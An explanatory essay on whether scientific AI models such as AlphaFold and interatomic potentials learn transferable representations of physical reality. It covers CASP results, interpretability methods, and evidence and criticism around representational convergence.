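# Whether AI models learn transferable representations of physical reality, and what this implies for general intelligence

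## Representations, transfer and the protein structure problem

A machine learning model converts each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which it uses to compute its output. In recent years researchers have trained models on protein structures, the energies of groups of atoms and planetary orbits, and some of these models now predict physical outcomes almost as accurately as a laboratory measurement. Researchers disagree about what these models have learned. Some think the representations capture structure in the physical world that carries over to new problems, while others think they capture patterns that work near the training data and fail further from it. People also disagree about whether this kind of success has any bearing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive tasks at or above human level.

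AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, comes up repeatedly in both arguments. DeepMind, a London laboratory, entered it in a scientific contest in 2020, where it beat every competitor by a wide margin.

### Accurate, encoded, used, transferable

The claim that a model "has learned physics" bundles together several claims that need different evidence.

A model's accuracy on new data is easy to check. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) calls this generalisation performance, and defines overfitting as doing much worse on unseen data than on training data. But accuracy alone reveals little about how a model gets its answers. A harbour clerk with fifty years of tide records can predict tomorrow's high water quite well without knowing anything about the Moon's gravity, but those records would be useless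 at a harbour on another coast.

Researchers examine a model's internal numbers to find out what it has learned. The model encodes a physical quantity, such as electric charge or the distance between two atoms, if they can recover that quantity from those numbers. It uses the quantity if changing the numbers that encode it changes the output accordingly. What the model has learned is transferable if it improves performance on another task or another kind of data, ideally out-of-distribution data, which are unlike anything in the training set. None of these properties guarantees the next. A model could encode charge without using it, or use charge correctly in proteins without getting any better at predicting the behaviour of a metal.

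Some philosophers of science would require still more before calling this understanding. Lawrence and colleagues review three accounts. Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a kind of compression, so that someone who understands a subject better can generate more information about it from less stored material. For Henk de Regt, scientists understand a theory if they can foresee its consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. Finnur Dellsén requires a model of what depends on what, and judges it by how accurate and comprehensive it is. Dellsén's account is the closest to the experimental work on AI models, since an experimenter can change one thing and see whether the prediction changes as the real outcome would.

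General intelligence is a further step. Definitions of AGI differ over how many tasks count and whether a system must learn new ones by itself, and the choice of definition affects how we classify AlphaFold. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, accepts that predictive models have impressive scientific capabilities but denies that prediction amounts to scientific autonomy, because people chose the problem, selected the training data and set the measure of success.

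### The protein structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Chains of several hundred are common, and biologists call each link a residue. In the cell, the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, with some stretches coiled into helices and others lying side by side as strands of a sheet. This shape, called the fold, largely determines what the protein can bind to and do. The protein structure problem is to compute the fold from the sequence of amino acids alone. Finding it by experiment takes months or years. The problem had been open for more than fifty years when *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described DeepMind's system. By then, experimenters had solved the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, while biologists knew billions of sequences.

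In the 1960s, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that trying every possible shape of a protein would take far too long. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take only three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer that checked ten trillion shapes a second would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second, because physical forces steer the chain so that it samples only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes.

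One response is to simulate those forces. Jumper and colleagues write that this had worked poorly even for moderate-sized proteins because the simulations take too much computing time, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and accurate models of the physics are hard to build. The alternative is to look at evolution. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a compensating mutation in the other. The two positions therefore tend to vary together across many related species, and biologists had used such correlations to infer contacts for years before AlphaFold 2.

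Structure prediction is also a narrower problem than folding, because it concerns only the chain's final shape and not the path the chain takes to reach it. A system could solve it completely and still provide no information about how folding happens.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that takes a protein's sequence and outputs coordinates for every non-hydrogen atom, without searching through shapes or simulating folding. A chain of 384 residues takes about a minute of processor time.

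Before the network runs, standard software searches databases for related proteins from any organism and lines up their sequences position by position. The result, a multiple sequence alignment, is a grid with a row for each related protein and a column for each residue. One of the databases, the Big Fantastic Database, groups some 2.2 billion sequences into about 66 million families. If experimenters have already solved the structure of a related protein, the network can also use that structure as an input, called a template.

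The network keeps two sets of numbers. One is a processed version of the alignment. The other is the pair representation, a square table with a cell for each pair of residues (90,000 cells for a chain of 300). Each cell holds a list of numbers describing how the two residues relate. Forty-eight processing blocks, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, then refine both sets in turn.

In every block, information passes from the alignment into the pair table. For residues i and j, the network multiplies the numbers it holds for i by those it holds for j within each aligned sequence s, and adds up the products over all the sequences:

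update to cell (i, j) ≈ Σₛ mₛᵢ ⊗ mₛⱼ

Here mₛᵢ stands for the numbers at position i of sequence s, and ⊗ for the table of all products between two lists. The sum can capture the fact that two columns vary together. The pair table in turn affects how the network weighs different parts of the alignment, so the network repeatedly uses each set of numbers to revise the other.

The pair table must also be geometrically consistent. If residue i lies 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from k, and k lies 5 ångströms from j, then i and j cannot be 20 ångströms apart. The network therefore updates each cell using pairs of other cells that form a triangle with it. The designers built in this pattern of computation, and the network learns from data how to use it.

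After the last block, a component called the structure module turns the pair table into a shape. It treats each residue as a free rigid body with its own position and orientation. All the residues start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module uses the table to move and rotate them over several rounds. The chain can break during this process, which lets every part adjust at once. Small additional networks compute the side-chain angles.

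The network then feeds its results back in as input and runs again, which is called recycling. To track how the predicted structure changed, the DeepMind team trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave 192 intermediate structures over four passes. The prediction for a protein called LmrP reached its final shape within the first few blocks, while the prediction for ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, changed shape several times and needed nearly the full depth of the network.

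After the network's last pass, AlphaFold 2 adjusts the bonds using a conventional physics program, the Amber force field. Jumper and colleagues found that this step removes physically impossible details but does not improve accuracy, so AlphaFold 2's accuracy comes from the trained network.

Along with the coordinates, the network outputs a confidence score for each residue, called the pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances around that residue will match the experimental structure. Across 10,795 chains that the network had not trained on, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76, so the score is useful but sometimes wrong.

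### What it trained on

The training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, up to April 2018. The main training objective superimposes the predicted structure on the true one at a single residue, measures how far all the atoms are from their true positions, caps the penalty for large errors, and repeats this for every residue. The network also learns to fill in hidden entries of the alignment. DeepMind used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a fresh network with three quarters of its examples drawn from these predictions and one quarter from the archive.

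None of these data contain forces or energies. Jumper and colleagues describe the design as a physical and geometric inductive bias, meaning that the architecture favours some kinds of function over others when the data leave several possible. They note that AlphaFold 2 forms hydrogen bonds properly without any term that scores them. This may be evidence that the network has learned physics, but the training structures are full of hydrogen bonds, so a network that reproduces typical structures will reproduce the bonds too.

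The role of the alignment is similarly ambiguous. Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 sequences, and adding sequences beyond about 100 helps little. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs evolutionary information to find the rough shape but not the fine detail. If so, the network relies on evolutionary information for the part of the problem that makes exhaustive search impossible. But *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that AlphaFold 2 and its successor predict a small fraction of natural proteins well without an alignment, and takes this as a sign that the networks have also learned physicochemical rules. The evidence is suggestive, though memorization of similar structures in the training set could produce the same result.

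### The CASP contests

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a blind test that has run every two years since 1994. Experimenters provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, most of the targets are harder to predict than the average newly solved structure.

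At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms on the best-fitting 95 per cent of residues, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines the contest's main score, GDT_TS, as the average of the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* places in the range of experimental structures. The same article recounts that Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said of the anonymous entry that the group had either come close to solving the problem or cheated. John Moult, who chairs CASP, told the closing session that the problem was solved for single protein chains.

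To check whether the network was simply recalling close relatives from its training set, Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 newer chains that had no close match among the training structures. The median error rose to 1.46 ångströms, still about the width of an atom. Part of the rise may come from scoring whole chains, where small errors in how two regions pack together add up, while CASP scores the regions separately. The network's accuracy therefore extends to new proteins of the sort that experimenters deposit in the archive, which is a weaker result than extending to new kinds of matter or altered chemistry.

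AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a co-folding model, which predicts a protein's structure together with any DNA, RNA, ions or small molecules, such as drugs, bound to it. The paper reports far greater accuracy on proteins with small molecules than the best specialised docking programs, which fit a small molecule into a protein's surface. A simpler component called the Pairformer, which works mainly on the pair table, replaced the Evoformer, as *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* explains. The final step now uses diffusion instead of rigid residues, starting from a random cloud of atoms and gradually removing the noise until a structure remains. *Review of AlphaFold 3* also outlines this technique.

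CASP16, held in 2024, is the latest round with published assessments. Predictions for single proteins had little room left to improve. Yuan and colleagues found no target whose overall fold the field had got wrong. The organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), attributes the lack of improvement since 2022 to uncertainty in the experiments. AlphaFold 3 was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2.

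Results were weaker elsewhere. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups reached high accuracy on only slightly more than half of the protein complexes. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard to predict, probably because the two partners did not evolve together, so their sequences contain no shared evidence of where they touch. For RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, deep learning did no better than older methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was available. For small molecules, AlphaFold 3 had a median error just over 1 ångström, but its failures raised the mean to nearly 2. The archive also already held related fragments for many of these compounds.

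Predictions of how tightly those small molecules bind were poor. The best rank correlation with experiment was 0.42, where 1 is perfect, and giving the teams the true structures did not help. Binding strength depends on energy, so if the methods had modeled the energies well, the true structures should have improved their predictions.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason for the poor RNA results is scarce data, since the archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether the models learned general principles of molecular structure from proteins. A model that had learned them should need fewer RNA examples, but nobody can say how many fewer.

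CASP17 has since taken place. CASP (2026) focused the round on areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded, after saying that the 2024 results suggested a plateau. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories, including single proteins. Its software runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best candidate structure. However, first-place rankings only compare teams with one another and don't show how closely any team's predictions matched experimental results.

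### How researchers test what a model has learned

Contest scores measure accuracy. Researchers have developed other tests for the remaining questions. Some score how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, and others probe what kind of function a model infers from limited data. The most common tests examine or perturb a single model.

A linear probe is a simple predictor fitted to a model's internal numbers. If h is the list of those numbers, the probe estimates a quantity y as w · h + b, with the weights w and the constant b chosen to fit known examples. If it works on new examples, the quantity is present in an easily readable form. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used a closely related method on three protein structure predictors: OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2; Boltz-1, modelled on AlphaFold 3; and ESMFold, which replaces the alignment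 with a language model trained on protein sequences. They subtracted the average internal state at negatively charged residues from the average at positively charged ones, and found that the resulting direction separated the two groups well in all three models.

Probe results are easy to overinterpret. The amino acid at a position almost entirely determines its charge, so a probe could recover charge from a model that has learned no physics. A fair test compares the probe with one fitted to the raw input or to an untrained network. AlphaFold 2 is trained in part to produce distances from its final pair table by a linear formula, so finding distances there with a linear probe confirms that the training worked. A failed probe is inconclusive, since the model may hold the quantity in a form the probe cannot read.

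A probe requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can reveal features nobody thought to search for. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal state from a large set of features, with only a few active for any one input. Researchers then examine which inputs activate each feature, and might find one that responds to metal-binding sites. But they label features based on the examples they inspect, and those labels may not fit other examples. Another training run may also divide the same internal state into different features. Like a probe, a sparse autoencoder shows what the internal state contains but not whether the model relies on it.

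Researchers can test whether a model uses part of its internal state by changing that part and observing the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and see what changes. Lu and colleagues copied states from a protein containing a hairpin, two strands joined by a tight turn, into the run for a protein with a helix in that place, and checked whether the prediction turned into a hairpin. Steering needs no second run, because researchers add a chosen direction, such as the one for charge, to the internal state. If the output changes in the expected way, that part of the state influences the result. Almost any large disturbance will change something, so researchers need a control for comparison. Lu and colleagues found that random directions of matched size had weaker effects than the charge direction. Even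 with a control, a result applies only to the inputs tested, and the altered state may be one that the model would never reach by itself.

A hypothetical example shows why both kinds of test are necessary. Suppose a network predicts how long a ball takes to fall in a vacuum. It receives the ball's height and mass and copies both into its internal state, but computes the time from the height alone, using t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 20 metres, it predicts 2.0 seconds. A linear probe recovers the mass perfectly from the internal state, so the network encodes mass. But patching in a mass ten times as large leaves the prediction at 2.0 seconds, while patching in a height of 5 metres reduces it to 1.0 second, which shows that the network uses height but not mass.

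Something similar happens in real predictors. Lu and colleagues could read charge from the sequence representation at every depth of the networks, but steering it produced hairpins mainly in the early blocks. In later blocks, the charge information in that representation had largely stopped affecting the predicted shape.

Researchers can also alter a model's input instead of its internals. The most informative changes are those for which physics and similarity to known structures predict different outcomes. One CASP16 target came close to this by accident. It was a fragment of a bird virus protein, cut at points where the natural protein is not cut. In the experimental structure, a segment that is probably a helix in the full protein folds back and joins a sheet. Most submitted predictions kept the helix. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the cut caused the change and that current methods,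 which respond weakly to truncation, missed it. Work on related viral proteins supports their view. Tests of this kind come closest to showing whether a model tracks causes, but they require a known correct answer, and a wrong prediction does not show which step inside the model failed.

Adaptation to new tasks is the direct test of transfer, and it matters most for foundation models, which developers train on broad data within one or more domains and then adapt to many uses. Researchers train the model a little further on a small dataset for the new task, then compare it with an identical network trained from random weights on the same small dataset. If the pretrained model does better, its earlier training helped. The result may overstate transfer, because the new task can overlap with the original training data, and a failure may be due to the adaptation method. Contests like CASP cannot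 provide this essential comparison. AlphaFold 3 handles proteins and RNA in one network and still trailed the best group on RNA at CASP16, but no one can tell how much its protein training helped without testing the same network trained on RNA alone.

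## The case that scientific models converge on one representation of matter

The argument for convergence is that a model that predicts how matter behaves must capture whatever determines that behaviour, which is the same for every model. Two accurate models should therefore encode the same molecules similarly, even if one takes in text and the other atomic coordinates, and they should become more similar as both improve. If researchers compare models and find this, the shared part of their representations probably comes from the world rather than the quirks of one training set, so it should carry over to new problems.

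### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The argument for convergence began with image and text models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks with different designs, training data and objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Pictures and captions each capture part of the same world, so a vision model and a language model that learn enough from their own data should represent that world in the same way.

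Huh and colleagues gave about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. They checked whether the items closest together in one model were also closest together in the other. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. However, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the trend was clear only for this comparison of neighbours. When Huh and colleagues compared the whole arrangement of items, they reported "a very weak trend".

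Landau and Keren (2026) write in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Huh and colleagues connect the hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. Bangachev and colleagues, who also support the hypothesis, write that if ground-truth representations exist, access to them would be hard to separate from general intelligence.

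### Measuring how similar two models are

To compare two models, researchers give both the same inputs, treat each representation, which is a list of numbers, as a point in space, and compare how each model's points relate to one another. They can't compare the lists directly, because the first number in one model's list doesn't correspond to the first number in the other's, and the lists may differ in length.

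The simplest way to compare two models' representations is to count the neighbours they share. Suppose two imaginary models each encode five molecules as single numbers. Model A's number is the boiling point in degrees Celsius: ethane −89, propane −42, methanol 65, ethanol 78 and water 100. Model B's number is the molecular mass: water 18, ethane 30, methanol 32, propane 44 and ethanol 46.

| Molecule | Two nearest in model A | Two nearest in model B | Shared |
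|---|---|---|---|
| Ethane | propane, methanol | methanol, water | 1 |
| Propane | ethane, methanol | ethanol, methanol | 1 |
| Methanol | ethanol, water | ethane, propane | 0 |
| Ethanol | methanol, water | propane, methanol | 1 |
| Water | ethanol, methanol | ethane, methanol | 1 |

The models share four neighbours out of a possible ten, an overlap of 0.4, which is slightly worse than chance. Each molecule has only four possible neighbours, so two random lists of two would share one entry on average, an overlap of 0.5. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that unrelated models have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With 25 neighbours and 50,000 inputs, chance overlap is only 0.0005.

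Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, extended the hypothesis from pictures and captions to chemistry. Their main measure is a refinement of neighbour overlap called CKNNA (centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, where "alignment" just means similarity):

CKNNA = S(K, L) / √(S(K, K) × S(L, L)), where S(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ

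K̄ᵢⱼ measures how similar the first model's representations of inputs i and j are (their inner product, minus the average), and L̄ᵢⱼ is the same for the second model. The factor αᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both models, and 0 otherwise. The score is close to 1 when the neighbourhoods match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If α is 1 for every pair, the formula becomes CKA (centred kernel alignment), the standard measure of global similarity.

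The team used three other measures. Distance correlation takes the distance between every pair of points in each model, subtracts the averages, and correlates the two sets of results. It is also global, because it uses every pair. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many variables are needed to describe the points in one model. One common method compares the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points fill a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, but if they fill ten dimensions, the second is only about 7 per cent farther away.

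The last measure, information imbalance, takes each input's nearest neighbour in model A and looks up its rank in model B:

Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

The measure is near 0 if inputs that are nearest neighbours in model A are also nearest neighbours in model B, and near 1 if the models are unrelated. It is asymmetric. If A encodes everything B does and more, A's neighbours will predict B's better than B's predict A's.

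### Fifty-nine models of matter

The 59 models include interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. There are also models that take molecules as text, in notations such as SMILES, along with protein models and three general-purpose language models. The inputs came from five collections:

- QM9 has about 134,000 small organic molecules with at most nine atoms heavier than hydrogen.
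- OMol25 has over 100 million molecular structures, many of them larger and more varied, including biomolecules and metal compounds.
- OMat24 has 118 million inorganic material structures, many of them far from equilibrium.
- sAlex is a varied sample of inorganic materials at equilibrium.
- The Protein Data Bank supplied the proteins.

The team drew 50,000 structures from each collection and recorded each model's representation of them in the last layer before the output. When a model represented each atom separately, the team averaged over the atoms.

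Many of the 59 models are closely related. The list includes several sizes of the same design and counts each language model three times, with different prompts, so the study has far fewer than 59 independent data points.

The most striking result is that, on QM9, models that take SMILES text had representations noticeably similar to those of interatomic potentials, especially the Orb family, even though the potentials take atomic coordinates. The similarity scores were lower than those between models of the same kind but higher than the best that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models. Edamadaka and colleagues' explanation is that QM9 molecules are small and close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the text, which lists the atoms and bonds, already contains most of the information in the coordinates. The language models' representations also resembled those of the text-based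 chemistry models when the prompt contained SMILES.

The similarity between sequence-based and structure-based protein models was nearly twice as high as in the best cases for small molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues connect this with evidence that large sequence models implicitly learn constraints on folding. Part of the similarity may have a simpler cause. ESM3 and ProstT5 each appear in the comparison twice, once with sequences as input and once with structures, and the same network is likely to represent both inputs in similar ways.

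Most models of molecules and materials also had representations with similar intrinsic dimensions, about 5 for QM9, 8 for sAlex, and 10 for OMat24 and OMol25, although the language models' representations had much higher dimensions on QM9. This fits the idea of a common representation, but it is weak evidence because two representations can have the same number of dimensions and encode different information.

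The main evidence for convergence is that the more accurately an interatomic potential predicted energies, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model, Meta's UMA Medium. The team measured accuracy on 1,000 OMat24 materials. Because the potentials had been trained on slightly different kinds of energy calculation, the team first subtracted the part of each energy that a linear formula could predict from the number of atoms of each element. The trend also appeared within families of models.

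The hypothesis predicts this, but there are other possible causes. All of these potentials learned energies from density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation, and most learned from the same approximation within it, PBE. Models trained on the same approximation will tend to become more alike as they fit it better, whether or not it is accurate. The recorded layer also sits just before the energy prediction, so accurate models have to encode similar information there. Finally, the team removed the effect of composition from the energies but not from the representations, so some of the similarity may reflect only which elements each material contains.

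On QM9, accuracy again went with similarity to the best model, this time a version of Orb-v3. One exception was a potential called MACE-OFF, which was accurate but quite different from the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think MACE-OFF settled into a local optimum that works for small organic molecules but not much beyond them. They point out that Orb-v3 does much better on a broader chemical benchmark. However, MACE-OFF had also trained on different data, with energies from a different approximation. This could also explain why it differs, if the other models resemble one another because of their training data.

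Training data strongly affects the representations a model learns. The team arranged the models in a tree by similarity, as biologists do with species, and MACE-OFF landed far from MACE-MP, which has a very similar design but was trained on materials. The training method can also affect representations. The Orb-v3 design doesn't guarantee that rotating a molecule leaves its predicted energy unchanged, but one version is penalized during training whenever its predictions break this symmetry. That version's representations were close to those of MACE and other models with the symmetry built in, while those of the version without the penalty were not.

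Other work casts some doubt on these similarities. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Li and Walsh (2026) that found almost no overlap between the nearest neighbours in Orb-v3 and in MACE. The choice of Orb-v3 version might explain some of the disagreement. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) also starts from the premise that different potentials organise chemical space in distinct ways.

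### Agreement on unfamiliar structures

Edamadaka and colleagues then compared familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, and the result limits their thesis. Most of the interatomic potentials had trained on OMat24 materials, but the large molecules in OMol25 were out-of-distribution for nearly all of them.

On the familiar materials, the accurate models had similar representations. Many of the weaker models represented the materials differently from one another, as shown by the high information imbalance between them. On the unfamiliar molecules, almost all the models did badly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. The team describes this as a collapse onto representations that lack features needed to describe large, complex molecules.

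Models can have similar representations because they all fail to capture the same information. Two people who can't read Chinese might sort a shelf of Chinese books almost identically, by size and colour. Similarly, models trained on crystals may all miss what matters about a large biomolecule and represent only the same coarse information, perhaps its size and the elements in it.

On familiar materials, models trained on the same data were the most alike, even when their architectures differed. For example, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were closer to Equiformer V2 models trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on an older dataset. On the unfamiliar molecules, models grouped by architecture instead.

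If you fit a straight line and a parabola to the same points, the two will nearly coincide among the points because the data constrain both. Far from the points, each continues in its own shape. A neural network's architecture acts like the shape of the curve. It determines, for instance, how the network combines information from neighbouring atoms and whether rotating a molecule changes its representation. These built-in tendencies are called the network's inductive bias. Training examples override most of them, but where there are no examples, the inductive bias determines how the network behaves.

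Bangachev and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared language models with models that turn text into numerical representations. The more common an English word was, the more similar the sets of words represented closest to it were across models. The mismatch shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the word's frequency, which is how random error usually shrinks as a sample grows. This suggests that models represent an input similarly to the extent that each was trained on enough data like it.

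The similarity measures also give conflicting results on unfamiliar molecules. Models were less similar on OMol25 than on OMat24 by CKNNA, but more similar by distance correlation and information imbalance, even though their predictions were worse on OMol25. A high global similarity score can therefore accompany poor representations. This weakens the evidence from the QM9 trend, which Edamadaka and colleagues measured with distance correlation because small molecules are out-of-distribution for most of the potentials and their neighbourhoods might not be meaningful. The OMat24 trend is stronger evidence because it uses neighbourhoods on familiar inputs, but those are also the inputs where shared training data has the most influence.

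Edamadaka and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that current materials models are limited by their data and are not yet foundational. They would call a model foundational only if it were both accurate and similar to other accurate models.

### Correcting for chance

Gröger and colleagues found that large models can look similar by chance, which is a more basic problem with the evidence for convergence. One cause is width, the number of entries in a representation. When two unrelated models with representations of width d are compared on n inputs, their expected CKA score grows roughly as d/n, because some patterns among so many numbers will match by chance. Another cause is depth. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, which tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows. Better models are often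 wider and deeper, so both effects can produce a trend that looks like convergence.

Their correction shuffles the inputs, so that the caption of a bridge might go with the picture of a cat, and recalculates the score, including the search for the best pair of layers. They repeat this several hundred times and find the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the scores exceed. A raw score s then becomes

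calibrated score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, while a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA, a measure of global similarity, and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a debiased version of CKA, it fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The correlations for local measures hardly changed, going from 0.85 to 0.84 for neighbour overlap and staying at 0.87 for CKNNA. Every pair was still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, but the tendency of global similarity to grow with ability mostly disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the full arrangement.

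The measures that Edamadaka and colleagues used fare differently under this criticism:

| Measure | What it compares | Kind | What Gröger and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKNNA | similarities between shared neighbours | local | trend survives calibration |
| Distance correlation | distances between all pairs | global | not tested; the trend in CKA, a close relative, largely disappears |
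| Information imbalance | rank in one model of the nearest neighbour in another | based on ranks | not tested |
| Intrinsic dimension | nothing; it describes one model at a time | neither | not applicable |

Wide representations should do little to inflate similarity as measured by information imbalance. A point's nearest neighbour in one model has an essentially random rank in an unrelated model, so the expected imbalance is about 1 at any width. Distance correlation is more vulnerable to this inflation because its formula has the same form as CKA's, with distances in place of inner products.

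Nobody appears to have published calibrated versions of these results for scientific models. But it is possible to estimate how much difference calibration would make. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA score of two randomly paired representations as

√(P_A × P_B)/(n − 1)

where P_A and P_B are the effective dimensions of the two models, roughly the number of directions in which their points vary substantially. These cannot exceed the width, which *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* puts at only a few hundred numbers for such models. If both effective dimensions were 100, the chance score would be 0.10 with 1,000 structures and 0.002 with 50,000. Assuming distance correlation behaves similarly, calibration would barely change the comparisons on 50,000 structures but could matter for the QM9 trend, which used 1,000. The problem with depth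 doesn't arise, because Edamadaka and colleagues used only the last layer.

Even for vision and language, the calibrated result is in dispute. Shi and colleagues argue that searching for the best pair of layers can make the trend in CKA disappear. Shuffled scores are highest in the layers with the largest effective dimension, so the threshold can rise faster with model size than the real score does. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend with model size. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, though their evidence for the reversal comes from small families of models and still needs a confirmatory test.

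Calibration also does not remove some confounders, because shuffling removes accidental matches but not real matches with an uninteresting cause. Shi and colleagues give the example of caption length. If long captions tend to go with crowded pictures, two models might place the same items together for that reason alone. The number of atoms in a molecule could have the same effect in chemistry.

### Neighbours without distances

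*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues conflated two differences between their measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so either difference could explain why the two measures gave different results.

To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects every point, and counted the links that two models share. After calibration, this overlap grew with model ability much as neighbour overlap did. Across the 204 pairs of vision and language models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.968.

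They then required distances to match as well. Each shared link counted for

exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ now sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link keeps about 39 per cent of its weight at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01. On average, neighbour overlap fell to 39.2 per cent of its original value at τ = 0.1 and 5.8 per cent at τ = 0.01, and tree overlap fell almost identically. Some fall is inevitable with a stricter test. The more informative finding is that the growth with model ability also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

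The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links the trees shared, so tree overlap mostly duplicates a local measure. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but they showed no established trend with model size.

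Bangachev and colleagues suggest why an object might have the same neighbours in two models even when the distances differ. Suppose each model encodes an object as a combination of a few attributes, so that ethanol might be "small", "contains oxygen" and "forms hydrogen bonds". Two molecules that share many attributes will be close together in any model that encodes those attributes. But one model may give more weight to oxygen and another to size, so the distances change while most of the neighbours stay the same.

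Two networks can have different nearest neighbours for the same input even when they share an architecture and training data. Shi and colleagues trained such image networks with two different objectives, both of which teach a network to place two views of one image close together. Networks with the same objective shared 72 or 64 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours, depending on the objective, while networks with different objectives shared only 31 per cent. Although 31 per cent is far above the chance level of about half a per cent, it shows that models of the same world, trained on the same data, don't necessarily learn the same representation. Many of the interatomic potentials have similar objectives as well as overlapping data, and each may partly explain their similarity.

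### What a shared representation is about

Landau and Keren object that even perfect convergence, however well measured, wouldn't establish what the shared representation is about. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose some state in your brain occurs whenever you see a dog, and occasionally when you see a horse in poor light. We would normally say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if correlation determined its meaning, it would never be mistaken. The state also correlates with the pattern of light on your retina, and correlation alone can't determine which of these it represents.

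Similarity scores compare patterns of correlation, so they have this problem too. Two interatomic potentials might have nearly identical representations that correlate with a material's true energy. Those representations would also correlate with the output of the PBE approximation, which the models learned to predict. Where PBE is accurate, we can't tell which of the two the representations capture. Both models could also reproduce PBE's errors, and their similarity would remain high.

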